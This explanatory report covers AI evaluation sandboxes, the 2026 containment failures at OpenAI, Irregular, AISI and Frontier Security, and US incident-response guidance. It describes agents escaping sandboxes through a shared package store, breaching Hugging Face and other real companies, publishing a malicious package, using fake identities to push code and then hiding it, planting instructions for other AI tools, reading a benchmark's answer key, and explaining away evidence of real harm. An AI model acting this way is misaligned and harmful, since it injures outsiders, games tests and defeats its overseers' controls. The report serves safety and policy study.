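# Whether AI evaluation sandboxes are covered by any safety standard or liability regime

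## What an evaluation sandbox is and who runs one

An evaluation sandbox is a set of isolated computers, networks, tools and monitoring for testing an AI model. The companies that make large AI models (the developers) use sandboxes for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a computer network. A sandbox has to let the model make the attempt without affecting anyone outside the test. In 2026 several sandboxes failed to contain the models, which reached the systems of outside organisations. That August, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* noted that questions about legal liability, disclosure and the adequacy of containment were unanswered. Knowing what a sandbox consists of and who holds each part helps identify which rules might answer them.

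### Why developers test with the safeguards off

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that evaluations inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also distinguishes safety evaluations, which measure a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, from tests of what a model is able to do. Most cyber tests measure capability, which is why they are run without the usual safeguards. A released model normally runs behind classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests and actions. If the filters stay on and the model scores badly, the developer cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or the filters blocked it. OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026, after its models broke into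 the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face. The report says that OpenAI runs cyber tests without its production classifiers to estimate a model's maximal capability and design safeguards to match.

"Safeguards off" can mean more than one thing. In the runs that Anthropic reviewed for *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had no classifiers and none of the usual misuse monitoring, but they kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training as well. A rule for tests with "safeguards disabled" would have to specify which of these it covers.

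Evaluators give models realistic tools for much the same reason. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests developers' models, explains in its *Incident Report* that it gave models access to the open internet because a capable human attacker would have it. The danger comes from combining an unfiltered model with an attacker's tools and an instruction to break in. Anthropic accepts that such testing is safe only if the containment holds, so the test environment has to prevent the harm that classifiers guard against in ordinary use.

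### One cyber evaluation from start to finish

Irregular, a security company that developers hire to test their models, describes a typical scenario in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The model must help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get sensitive data from a production database. To do this, it has to map the company's machines, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. This is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the evaluator hides a piece of information on another machine and the model decides how to reach it.

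The model itself usually sits outside the sandbox. It is connected to the sandbox by a harness, software that gives the model its task and tools and records what it does. In Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, the model generates a command, the harness sends it to a machine in the sandbox to be executed, and the harness returns the output to the model. This can happen hundreds of times in one run. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, this arrangement is more secure because everything inside the sandbox starts with a command from outside. AISI also acknowledges that an agent (a model equipped with tools and acting over many steps) might one day attack the harness's code from inside the sandbox.

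An evaluation sandbox contains isolated machines. OpenAI gave each run its own container, a walled-off share of a computer with its own files and programs. Each container had a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. AISI's toolkit also supports containers, and for high-risk tests it offers virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer and isolate more strongly. AISI classifies isolation on three axes: which tools the model may use, whether it can break out onto the host computer, and what it can reach over the network. An environment can be more tightly isolated on one axis than on another. In the test behind its incident report, for example, AISI used virtual machines to shield its own systems but left the internet open.

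To create a simulated target, Irregular's engineers choose a fictional company name, check that no real firm uses it, build the network, and put the target's name and internal addresses into the model's instructions. The name check becomes outdated as people register new domains, so Irregular now wants evaluators to repeat it before each run.

A sandbox can contain fake credentials, like the private keys in the employee scenario, and real ones that its own infrastructure needs. OpenAI's agents shared a working credential for Artifactory, an internal store from which they could install software packages. Redwood Research, which investigated the OpenAI incident, reports that a single set of experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and that OpenAI intended to isolate them fully from one another. Sharing a store and a credential was a weak point in that plan.

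Operators also decide whether to allow egress, the network traffic that leaves the test environment. They can forbid it, restrict it to an allowlist of approved addresses, or leave it open. OpenAI allowed limited access. Its containers fetched packages from internal mirrors, including Artifactory, and some workloads could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. Settings varied by workload. Anthropic says that most of its cyber environments have no internet connection and that it tells the model so. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical because real attackers rely on the internet, and a scenario without it is less realistic.

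Operators have tightened their practices since the summer. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, which AISI published on 1 October 2026, reports stricter internet controls, real-time monitoring and the resumption of most evaluation work. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic has temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access. The operators chose these measures themselves and can reverse them.

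The harness and the network produce far more logs during a run than anyone can read. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's deployment and finishes the work in 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic's retrospective review covered 141,006 runs. Ordinary security software is of limited help because the exercise is itself an attack, so nearly everything in it looks suspicious. Irregular says incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in the run.

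Finally, someone has to be able to stop the run. At AISI, the security team noticed odd traffic, and staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. General monitoring had caught the traffic after the fact; AISI had nothing in place to watch the evaluation as it ran. At OpenAI, an alert on 27 June led responders to an evaluation whose agents were scanning the research network. The on-call staff could have intervened, but they misjudged the alert and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, proposes a protocol for settling such matters early. Evaluators would state the objective and scope, list every tool, credential and egress path, test those paths before the run, preserve the logs, and decide who pauses, escalates and notifies. The proposal comes from a preprint that relies on two company disclosures, which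 Siddik treats as preliminary, but it is a serviceable list of what a rule could require.

A more formal inventory comes from three researchers at Fujitsu. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, write a sandbox as

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

In the employee scenario, the system under test (U) is the model, the environment around it (E) is the fictional company, the boundary (B) is the container and network rules, the monitors (M) are the logging, and the means of intervention (I) is the power to halt. C is the inputs that the experimenter controls, and A is the evidence that survives the run. R is the residual risk, which covers whatever crosses the boundary despite the controls and is the starting point for an injured outsider's claim.

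### Who controls which part

One organisation can provide every part of a sandbox, but often several share the work. The developer has the model and decides who may run it without classifiers. A contracted evaluator may supply the scenario, the targets and the machines. A cloud host may own the hardware and the network, as one did for part of OpenAI's research environment. A public institute may run everything except the model. The accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and AISI published in 2026 show three arrangements.

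| | OpenAI, testing in-house | Anthropic, testing with Irregular | AISI, testing developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the model | OpenAI | Anthropic | Several models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's |
| Who ran it without classifiers | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI, as the developers' trusted partner |
| Who set the task | OpenAI, with the ExploitGym benchmark | Anthropic (prompt) and Irregular (scenario and target) | AISI |
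| Who ran the target network | OpenAI | Irregular | AISI |
| Internet access | Limited to internal mirrors and, for some workloads, a web cache | None according to the prompt, live in fact | Open on purpose |
| Who halted the tests | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |

Anthropic did not control the network in its case. It says it uses outside partners because they offer more varied environments than it could build alone and give an independent view of its models. This meant that each company knew only part of the set-up. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but Irregular's environment did have access. Anthropic says that neither company was aware of the misconfiguration, which it attributes to a misunderstanding. Irregular says that access was "unintentionally made available" and promises a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up with its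 customers. Both companies have an interest in who is blamed, so neither account settles who should have checked.

The same contractor can also test models for several developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Contractors cannot always insist on more time for checks. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade said that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that the AI companies "have all the bargaining power".

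The developer can also run the infrastructure while an outside evaluator supplies the questions. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements of this kind with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their access to unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems within OpenAI. A law that binds only developers would cover the operator in this arrangement but not Irregular. If the law instead bound only whoever runs the network, it would cover Irregular but not the company that removed the classifiers.

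### The other kind of sandbox

Lawyers use "sandbox" to mean a regulatory sandbox, a legal scheme in which a company tries out a product under an authority's supervision. The European Union's AI Act, a binding regulation in force since August 2024, provides for such schemes. Singh and colleagues distinguish a regulatory sandbox from an evaluation sandbox by its boundary, which is set by process and law rather than by machines and network rules. A regulatory sandbox produces approvals, plans and reports, which do not amount to technical validation, while an evaluation sandbox produces logs and traces.

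Evaluation sandboxes and regulatory sandboxes can overlap, and Singh and colleagues use "AI sandbox" as an umbrella term for both. But a developer can run an evaluation sandbox without a regulator, and a company in a regulatory sandbox may have no isolated network. The AI Act's provisions on regulatory sandboxes are therefore not evidence that EU law governs how a hacking test is contained.

### Standards, contracts and liability rules

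A technical standard is a published specification of what something must have or do, precise enough for someone to check. For a test environment, it might require the operator to try every route to the internet before a run and record the results. A standard becomes binding only when a statute, a contract or a certification scheme requires compliance with it.

A developer and an evaluator can agree by contract who controls the sandbox's outbound network traffic, who monitors the logs and who bears the cost of a failure. The contract may include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses or legal claims. If the model breaks into an outsider's server, the outsider ordinarily cannot enforce the contract because they are not a party to it.

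A liability rule determines who must compensate whom after harm has occurred. In negligence, a court asks whether the defendant fell below the standard of care, meaning the precautions it expects of a reasonable party in that position. Other rules impose liability without fault. Parties can write a safety standard into a contract, and a court can treat that standard as evidence of what reasonable care involves. Without an accepted standard, the court has less evidence for judging the defendant's conduct.

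### Six questions about coverage

Whether a given law, standard or contract covers an evaluation sandbox depends on six questions.

1. Does it reach test environments before a model's release? Many rules for products begin when a product goes on the market, and these tests mostly happen earlier.
2. Does it bind whoever operates them? The operator may be a developer, a contractor or a public institute.
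3. Does it set a requirement that can be checked? "Appropriate security" leaves room for argument in a way that "no route to the public internet" does not.
4. Does anyone check? The operator's own assurance is weaker evidence than an inspection, particularly where the operator has misunderstood its own set-up.
5. Is there a consequence for failure, such as a fine, a lost contract or an order to stop testing?
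6. Is an injured outsider compensated? A fine goes to the state and an indemnity to the other contracting party, so a "yes" to the fifth question does not settle this one.

AEF-1, a voluntary standard of "minimum operating conditions" that several evaluation organisations have adopted, shows that a standard can cover an evaluation without creating liability. It applies to tests before release and states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, compared its work on OpenAI's Astra model with that figure. It had agreed to five business days and, as NPR reports, received four. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall. AEF-1 gave it no power to make OpenAI wait. The standard is a list of questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest, and it gives outsiders no claim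 to compensation.

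## How test environments failed in 2026

Test environments failed in four ways in 2026. OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment. The contractor Irregular accidentally left an internet connection open while testing models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. AISI deliberately gave models internet access, and some of them used it against real people. Frontier Security, a US testing firm, used an allowlist that let a model download the answers to its test. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, a trade review of the disclosures, warns against treating them as repeats of the same escape. A precaution that would have stopped one of these failures would often not have prevented the others.

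### OpenAI's models escape through a package store

OpenAI's agents got out through Artifactory, the shared package store, which could fetch things from the internet on their behalf. OpenAI traces the first attempt to 8 May, two months before the breach of Hugging Face. An agent in a training run tried to make the store retrieve files that it needed for a spreadsheet task but could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. Within days, other agents were using their shared credential to leave notes for one another in the store, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the store that gave them internet access. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

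On 26 June agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the store. An alert came the next day, but on-call staff misjudged it and the run continued. Responders found the takeover only after heavy agent traffic knocked the store offline on 4 July. They shut the store down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. A day later agents reached the internet again through a different flaw that OpenAI hadn't known about.

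The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed, and combined them with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve the company's datasets, and copied four private code repositories. They went from the first worker to administrative control across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions from the intrusion, according to SC Media. The agents also stored credentials and attack tools in a user's account on another service, which OpenAI does not name, and took over a customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal to use as a relay.

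OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack on Hugging Face. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation, on 19 July, concerned what agents were doing to its own infrastructure. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself. Hugging Face published an account on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

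Independent reviewers examined only part of this history. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published a 91-page review of the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). For May and June, when staff had several chances to intervene, the main evidence is OpenAI's own account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets that account as a record of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

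The day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, it reported that another pre-release model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, the code-hosting site. In April, according to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then went beyond the challenge by building a route to the wider internet.

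### Irregular leaves a connection open

No model had to break out of anything in Irregular's environments, because the machines were online, contrary to the prompts. Anthropic found three resulting incidents when it searched its 141,006 runs in July:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognised the company as real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
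- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. In the hour or so before PyPI removed it, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and ended the attack.

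That makes six runs in three incidents, but the count has since risen to seven runs in four incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no other case of similar or greater severity. The later assessment also says that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account had not mentioned.

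The other developers' cases are less well documented. In a post on outside tests of its models, OpenAI (2026) says that one model exploited a basic weakness in a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness at a company Meta has not named. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta has not confirmed a news report that the model also altered that company's internal environment. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. In one run, it guessed a password at a real company with the fictional target's name. In two others, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, it searched the web for that name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories and used them.

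Irregular traces all of its customers' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, the malicious-employee exercise in which the fictional company's name matched a real one. This explanation fits the Opus 4.7 runs, OpenAI's case and Google's three breaches, since even the two that hit companies with other names began with a search for the fictional company's name. It probably fits Meta's case too, though Meta has published too little for outsiders to check. It does not fit Anthropic's other incidents. Anthropic says that each of the three it found in July involved a different fictional scenario, and the PyPI attack began with made-up instructions for new developers and involved no matching name. The defect common to all these cases is the open connection.

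Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a related complaint in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. He said a shared root cause "is not the same thing as a single incident". He also noticed that Irregular explains the name clash in three ways: its staff overlooked the domain, the domain was obscure, and new domains can appear after an evaluation has been designed. Irregular does not say which happened. Its proposed fix, rechecking names before each run, is aimed at the third explanation.

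### Was it the environment or the model?

In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than one of alignment, meaning the model's disposition to act as its developer intends. It has since changed its view and now attributes them partly to biased reasoning, in which the model explained away signs that the internet was real, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. It reached this view mainly by reading the models' actions and written reasoning. It also used resampling, which means restarting a model from a point in the original transcript, sometimes after changing the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. In a simulated replica of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly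 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying simulation results to real systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes its agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. But according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google told the Wall Street Journal that it saw no misalignment in Gemini's case, because the model stopped each time it realised that it had broken into a real service. Anthropic's resampling gives some reason to doubt that argument. Its internal research model had also stopped, but it carried on attacking in most reruns from the same transcript, so Anthropic thinks the original outcome may have been luck. Google has not published a comparable test.

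If the model is at fault, as the revised diagnosis suggests, containment is if anything more important, because an operator cannot count on the model to notice the boundary and respect it. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### AISI grants internet access on purpose

AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions outside the test's scope. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5, which it ran 43 times, and two to one of its 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. That means nine Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, went out of scope. Most of the activity came from one agent pursuing one sustained course of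 action, so this proportion is a poor guide to how often it would happen elsewhere.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other companies' AI coding tools to pick up. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

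According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits. It did not specify what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. The law firm Pinsent Masons says AISI's technical report identifies this omission as one possible contributing factor.

AISI correctly stresses that no model escaped its sandbox, since the network worked as AISI had configured it. The failure was one of judgement, because AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

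### An allowlist that reached the answer key

Frontier Security was using AISI's benchmark software to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The sandbox blocked most of the web, but its allowlist, intended for package maintenance, included GitHub, which hosted the benchmark's own code. Kimi K3 copied the repository and read the answer key instead of solving the task. ComplexDiscovery classifies this as a failure of egress control and benchmark integrity, not an escape. Frontier Security clarified on 8 August that the model never had unrestricted internet access.

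The published account describes no intrusion into anyone's systems. The incident damaged the test, since Kimi K3 would have received credit for skills it had not used. The allowlist put the answers within the model's reach. Frontier's chief executive, whose firm sells evaluations, blamed the model's lack of guardrails, which may also have contributed.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control how others set up tests of it, so a rule that bound only developers would not have covered this case.

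### How long it took to notice, and to tell

Detection took from a few days to more than half a year. The table gives dates for the cases where an agent reached someone else's systems and enough information is public to compare them.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | When the outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 19–20 July | 20 July, from OpenAI |
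| Anthropic's models at Irregular, first three incidents | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic was still trying to reach one company on 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident at Irregular | January | Anthropic, August | Date not stated |
| Google's model at Irregular | May | Irregular told the developers in late July | Date not stated |
| AISI's cyber ranges | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | GitHub heard before AISI's report came out in early August |
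| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Not stated | 10 September |

AISI acted quickly because its security team noticed unusual traffic while the evaluation was still running. Anthropic was slow to notice, but once it began looking on 23 July, it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and notified the companies four days later. The two it could reach had not detected the intrusion themselves and might never have known about it if Anthropic hadn't looked.

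Google did not confirm the May breaches until September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, although the Business Times reports that Irregular told the developers in late July. Google did not think the breaches warranted public disclosure because they had done no harm to the companies. It says it informed the three companies and notified the authorities, but gives no date for either, so the four months of public silence do not show whether it notified them promptly or very late.

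OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion 84 days after it happened. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* lists the portal, which the agency Services Australia runs, among the outsiders that agents reached during "training or evaluations", without saying which. The timing does not settle this, because OpenAI's agents reached outside services from training runs in May and from evaluations in July. The case can therefore be used to compare disclosure delays, but it has not been shown to be a test environment failure. The same caution applies to RubyGems, a registry of Ruby software, which Engadget says OpenAI's agents hacked in May.

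Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. The TechRadar column says organisations usually keep logs for 90 days. An organisation that did so and was notified after 84 days would have less than a week to save the earliest records. A company that Claude attacked in January would have lost those records months before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. The column also cites a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days.

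### Why the totals disagree

There is no authoritative count of these incidents. The TechRadar column says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent action between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Its author, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, puts the real number at "most likely over 80". That figure is his own tally, and the column does not set out the cases behind it. It may be right, but it should not serve as a baseline for legislation.

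Part of the difficulty is that people count different things. The Opus 4.7 attacks were four runs but one incident with one victim, whereas the PyPI attack was a single run that reached 15 systems. AISI reports one incident, ten runs and 19 actions. Irregular describes one underlying issue, while its customers see several breaches. A reporting rule would have to choose a unit, and the choice could change a company's total severalfold.

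The failure rates cannot safely be compared either. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 came from a large, mixed collection of evaluations, while AISI's ten in 122 came from one difficult challenge with open internet access. Anthropic's figure also depended on the company's initial judgement of which runs could have reached the internet, which proved incomplete. Siddik compared the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that they establish neither a common technical cause nor a recurrence rate. Later disclosures have added cases but have not provided a better denominator.

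### Different failures need different duties

A rule that said only "isolate the test environment" would have made little difference at OpenAI, which had designed its environment to be isolated. On 9 July its outbound controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got around them through the package store. To address this kind of failure, a rule would have to treat every service the sandbox shares with other systems as a possible exit and require a further barrier behind it. The rule would also have to cover alerts, because OpenAI had technical warnings in June and early July but no one with the duty to keep the tests stopped until the cause was understood.

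Irregular's failure called for a much simpler check. Before a run starts, someone tries to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and records the result. Anthropic accepts that validating every access path beforehand would have helped expose the problem sooner. A rule requiring this check would need to name who does it, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the whole set-up.

At AISI, that check would have found an internet connection, but the run would have gone ahead because the connection was intentional. The useful duties there are to justify internet access for the particular test, specify what the agent may do with it, and have a person or system that monitors the agent and can cut off its access. AISI has since adopted similar measures. For Frontier, the relevant duty would be to check everything the model could obtain from each address on the allowlist. GitHub, for example,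 hosts published answer keys as well as software packages that a model may reasonably need.

Monitoring would help in most of these cases, but a duty simply to monitor would leave much unspecified. When Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its own incidents, those that can block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion.

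Checking that the task can be solved is a precaution rarely raised in discussions of containment. Agents often left the intended path after getting stuck. OpenAI's May episode began with files that the agent could not open. Claude turned to real companies when it had trouble reaching its simulated targets, and the January incident came after the model tried and failed to abort its task. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt suggested that no legitimate solution existed. This pattern rests on a handful of anecdotes, and AISI saw the same behaviour in runs with adequate instructions. Still, checking for a workable solution takes little effort, and AISI now intends to do it.

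### One evaluator, several developers

Irregular's open connection affected models from four competing developers. An evaluator builds an environment once and uses it for many customers, so one mistake can affect every test run in it. The known breaches occurred from January to at least May, and during that time no customer's checks revealed the defect to the others.

OpenAI learned largely by accident of a second incident involving its models, this one at its contractor Irregular. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, which prompted its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, which led Irregular to tell OpenAI about the second incident on 29 July. No published duty to warn other customers prompted any of these steps.

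When developers share an evaluator, one developer's model can also build on the misconduct of another's. During AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. Separate virtual machines protected AISI's own systems but could not isolate the agents from one another once they all had internet access.

SC Media proposes that buyers of such evaluations ask whether the evaluator, if it discovered a fault three months later, could identify which past runs used the faulty configuration. An evaluator that cannot do this has to reconstruct its history from whatever logs remain, while its customers wait to learn whether their models attacked anyone. The people attacked are in a worse position because they are not customers and may not know that the evaluator exists. Irregular's August account gave no total or dates, so a company with an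 unexplained break-in from the spring cannot use it to tell whether an AI test was responsible.

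## Government guidance and company rules for test environments

In the autumn of 2026 the United States and Australia each published guidance on running environments for testing AI agents. Britain offered shorter advice and tightened its own institute's procedures, and developers wrote new rules for themselves and their contractors. None of these texts is law, but operators can already follow them, and legislators and contract drafters can copy from them.

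### Who the US practices are for

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents while agents are in training or under test. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, but companies that deploy such agents may use them too.

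"Super intelligence" here means AI. A recent executive order told federal agencies to use the term in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The incident response practices concern agents that exist today.

In remarks reported in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA described the audience more narrowly, singling out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards and other high-risk systems that the public cannot use. This description closely fits a dangerous-capability evaluation. The audience also includes contractors such as Irregular, because the agencies define it by what an organisation does, regardless of who owns the model.

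The document has no legal force, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the document is expressly not legal or compliance guidance. However, other laws impose some of the duties it mentions, such as reporting certain cyber incidents to CISA.

### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight, and they can be explicit or implicit. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

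The existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident depends on whether information or a system is in jeopardy, while the new definition depends on the source of the incident. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fits both. When an agent in AISI's tests invented identities to press a software maintainer, the deception alone could count as a control incident, even if no computer had been compromised. The agencies give unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example. An incident also need not affect any outsider, so OpenAI would have had one to record in May, when its agents began passing notes through the package store.

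"Uninstructed" is the hardest word to apply. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. Irregular's scenario told the model to attack a company with a particular name, and a real company had that name. The attack probably counts as uninstructed, because the instructions implied a boundary by describing a simulated network without internet access, and the agencies list exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error among their examples. The operator could still argue that the model was following its instructions. The answer matters little while reporting is voluntary, but it could determine whether anyone has to report if a statute or contract copies the definition.

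### The ten practices

The agencies sort the practices into five stages. The table condenses what each practice involves for a test environment.

| Stage | Practice | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Limits each agent's access, network routes and contact with other agents, and tests the controls before relying on them |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Scores severity, runs drills, works with outside auditors and opens a channel for reports from outsiders |
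| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Defines each agent's boundary and watches the model, the harness, the host machine and the network |
| Detect | 4. Securing the monitors | Keeps agents away from monitors and logs, and stages attacks on the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserves model weights, environments and time-stamped logs as far as the investigation needs them |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stops the affected runs automatically, pauses similar agents and revokes credentials |
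| Recover | 7. Containment before restart | Rebuilds from verified copies, checks the barriers and records the decision to resume |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notifies those whose systems the agent compromised or exploited |
| Report | 9. Government | Meets legal reporting duties, then volunteers further details to NIST and the NSA |
| Report | 10. The public | Publishes details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

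The monitoring and evidence practices are designed for agents that may mislead the people reviewing their work. Operators can plant canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone beyond its boundary. They log the tool calls the system refused as well as those it carried out. Humans verify the key facts of an incident, and models from a different family than the agent's cross-check them, because a monitor built on the same model may share the agent's blind spots.

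### Limits on access

The controls under practice 1 are the closest the US government has come to describing a safe evaluation sandbox. An agent gets only the access it needs for its task. Its network traffic passes through a monitored gateway, with a strict allowlist "where possible". The operator uses disposable infrastructure where it can, confines agents to intended communication channels, and looks for places where an agent could persist after a run. The agencies are particularly concerned about channels through which an agent could copy model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or run a model without monitoring.

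These controls fit the OpenAI incident fairly well. The package store persisted between runs, which conflicts with the advice on disposable infrastructure, and agents could leave messages in it, which conflicts with the advice on communication between agents. The agencies also tell operators to design on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities, as OpenAI's agents did twice in the same store.

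For Irregular's open connection, the agencies advise testing control measures before using them, but they do not specify in that practice whether the developer or the contractor should run the test. Frontier Security already had an allowlist, but would have needed to apply the principle of necessary access to the contents of each address on it.

Therule's phrase "where possible" gives evaluators wide discretion, as AISI's case shows. An evaluator can say that a strict allowlist was impossible because the test depended on the model finding its own tools online. An auditor can check whether a machine has a route to the internet, but whether a narrower route was possible depends on what the evaluator wanted to measure, which the evaluator knows far more about. Another control, under which the operator gives agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and the rules of engagement,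 fits AISI's case better. AISI's prompt did not say what agents were allowed to do on the open internet.

The agencies recommend using both humans and AI systems to attack the controls before deployment. But an AI system that tries to break a sandbox may succeed, so they advise using one only where actions outside its task could not harm critical systems. They leave AI red-teaming for critical systems to future work, along with a scale for scoring incident severity.

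### Auditors and the decision to restart

Under practice 2, operators work with independent outside auditors and evaluators, who assess the control, monitoring and detection arrangements. Operators also do a structured risk assessment before training runs, evaluations or deployments, and they start or resume this work only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk.

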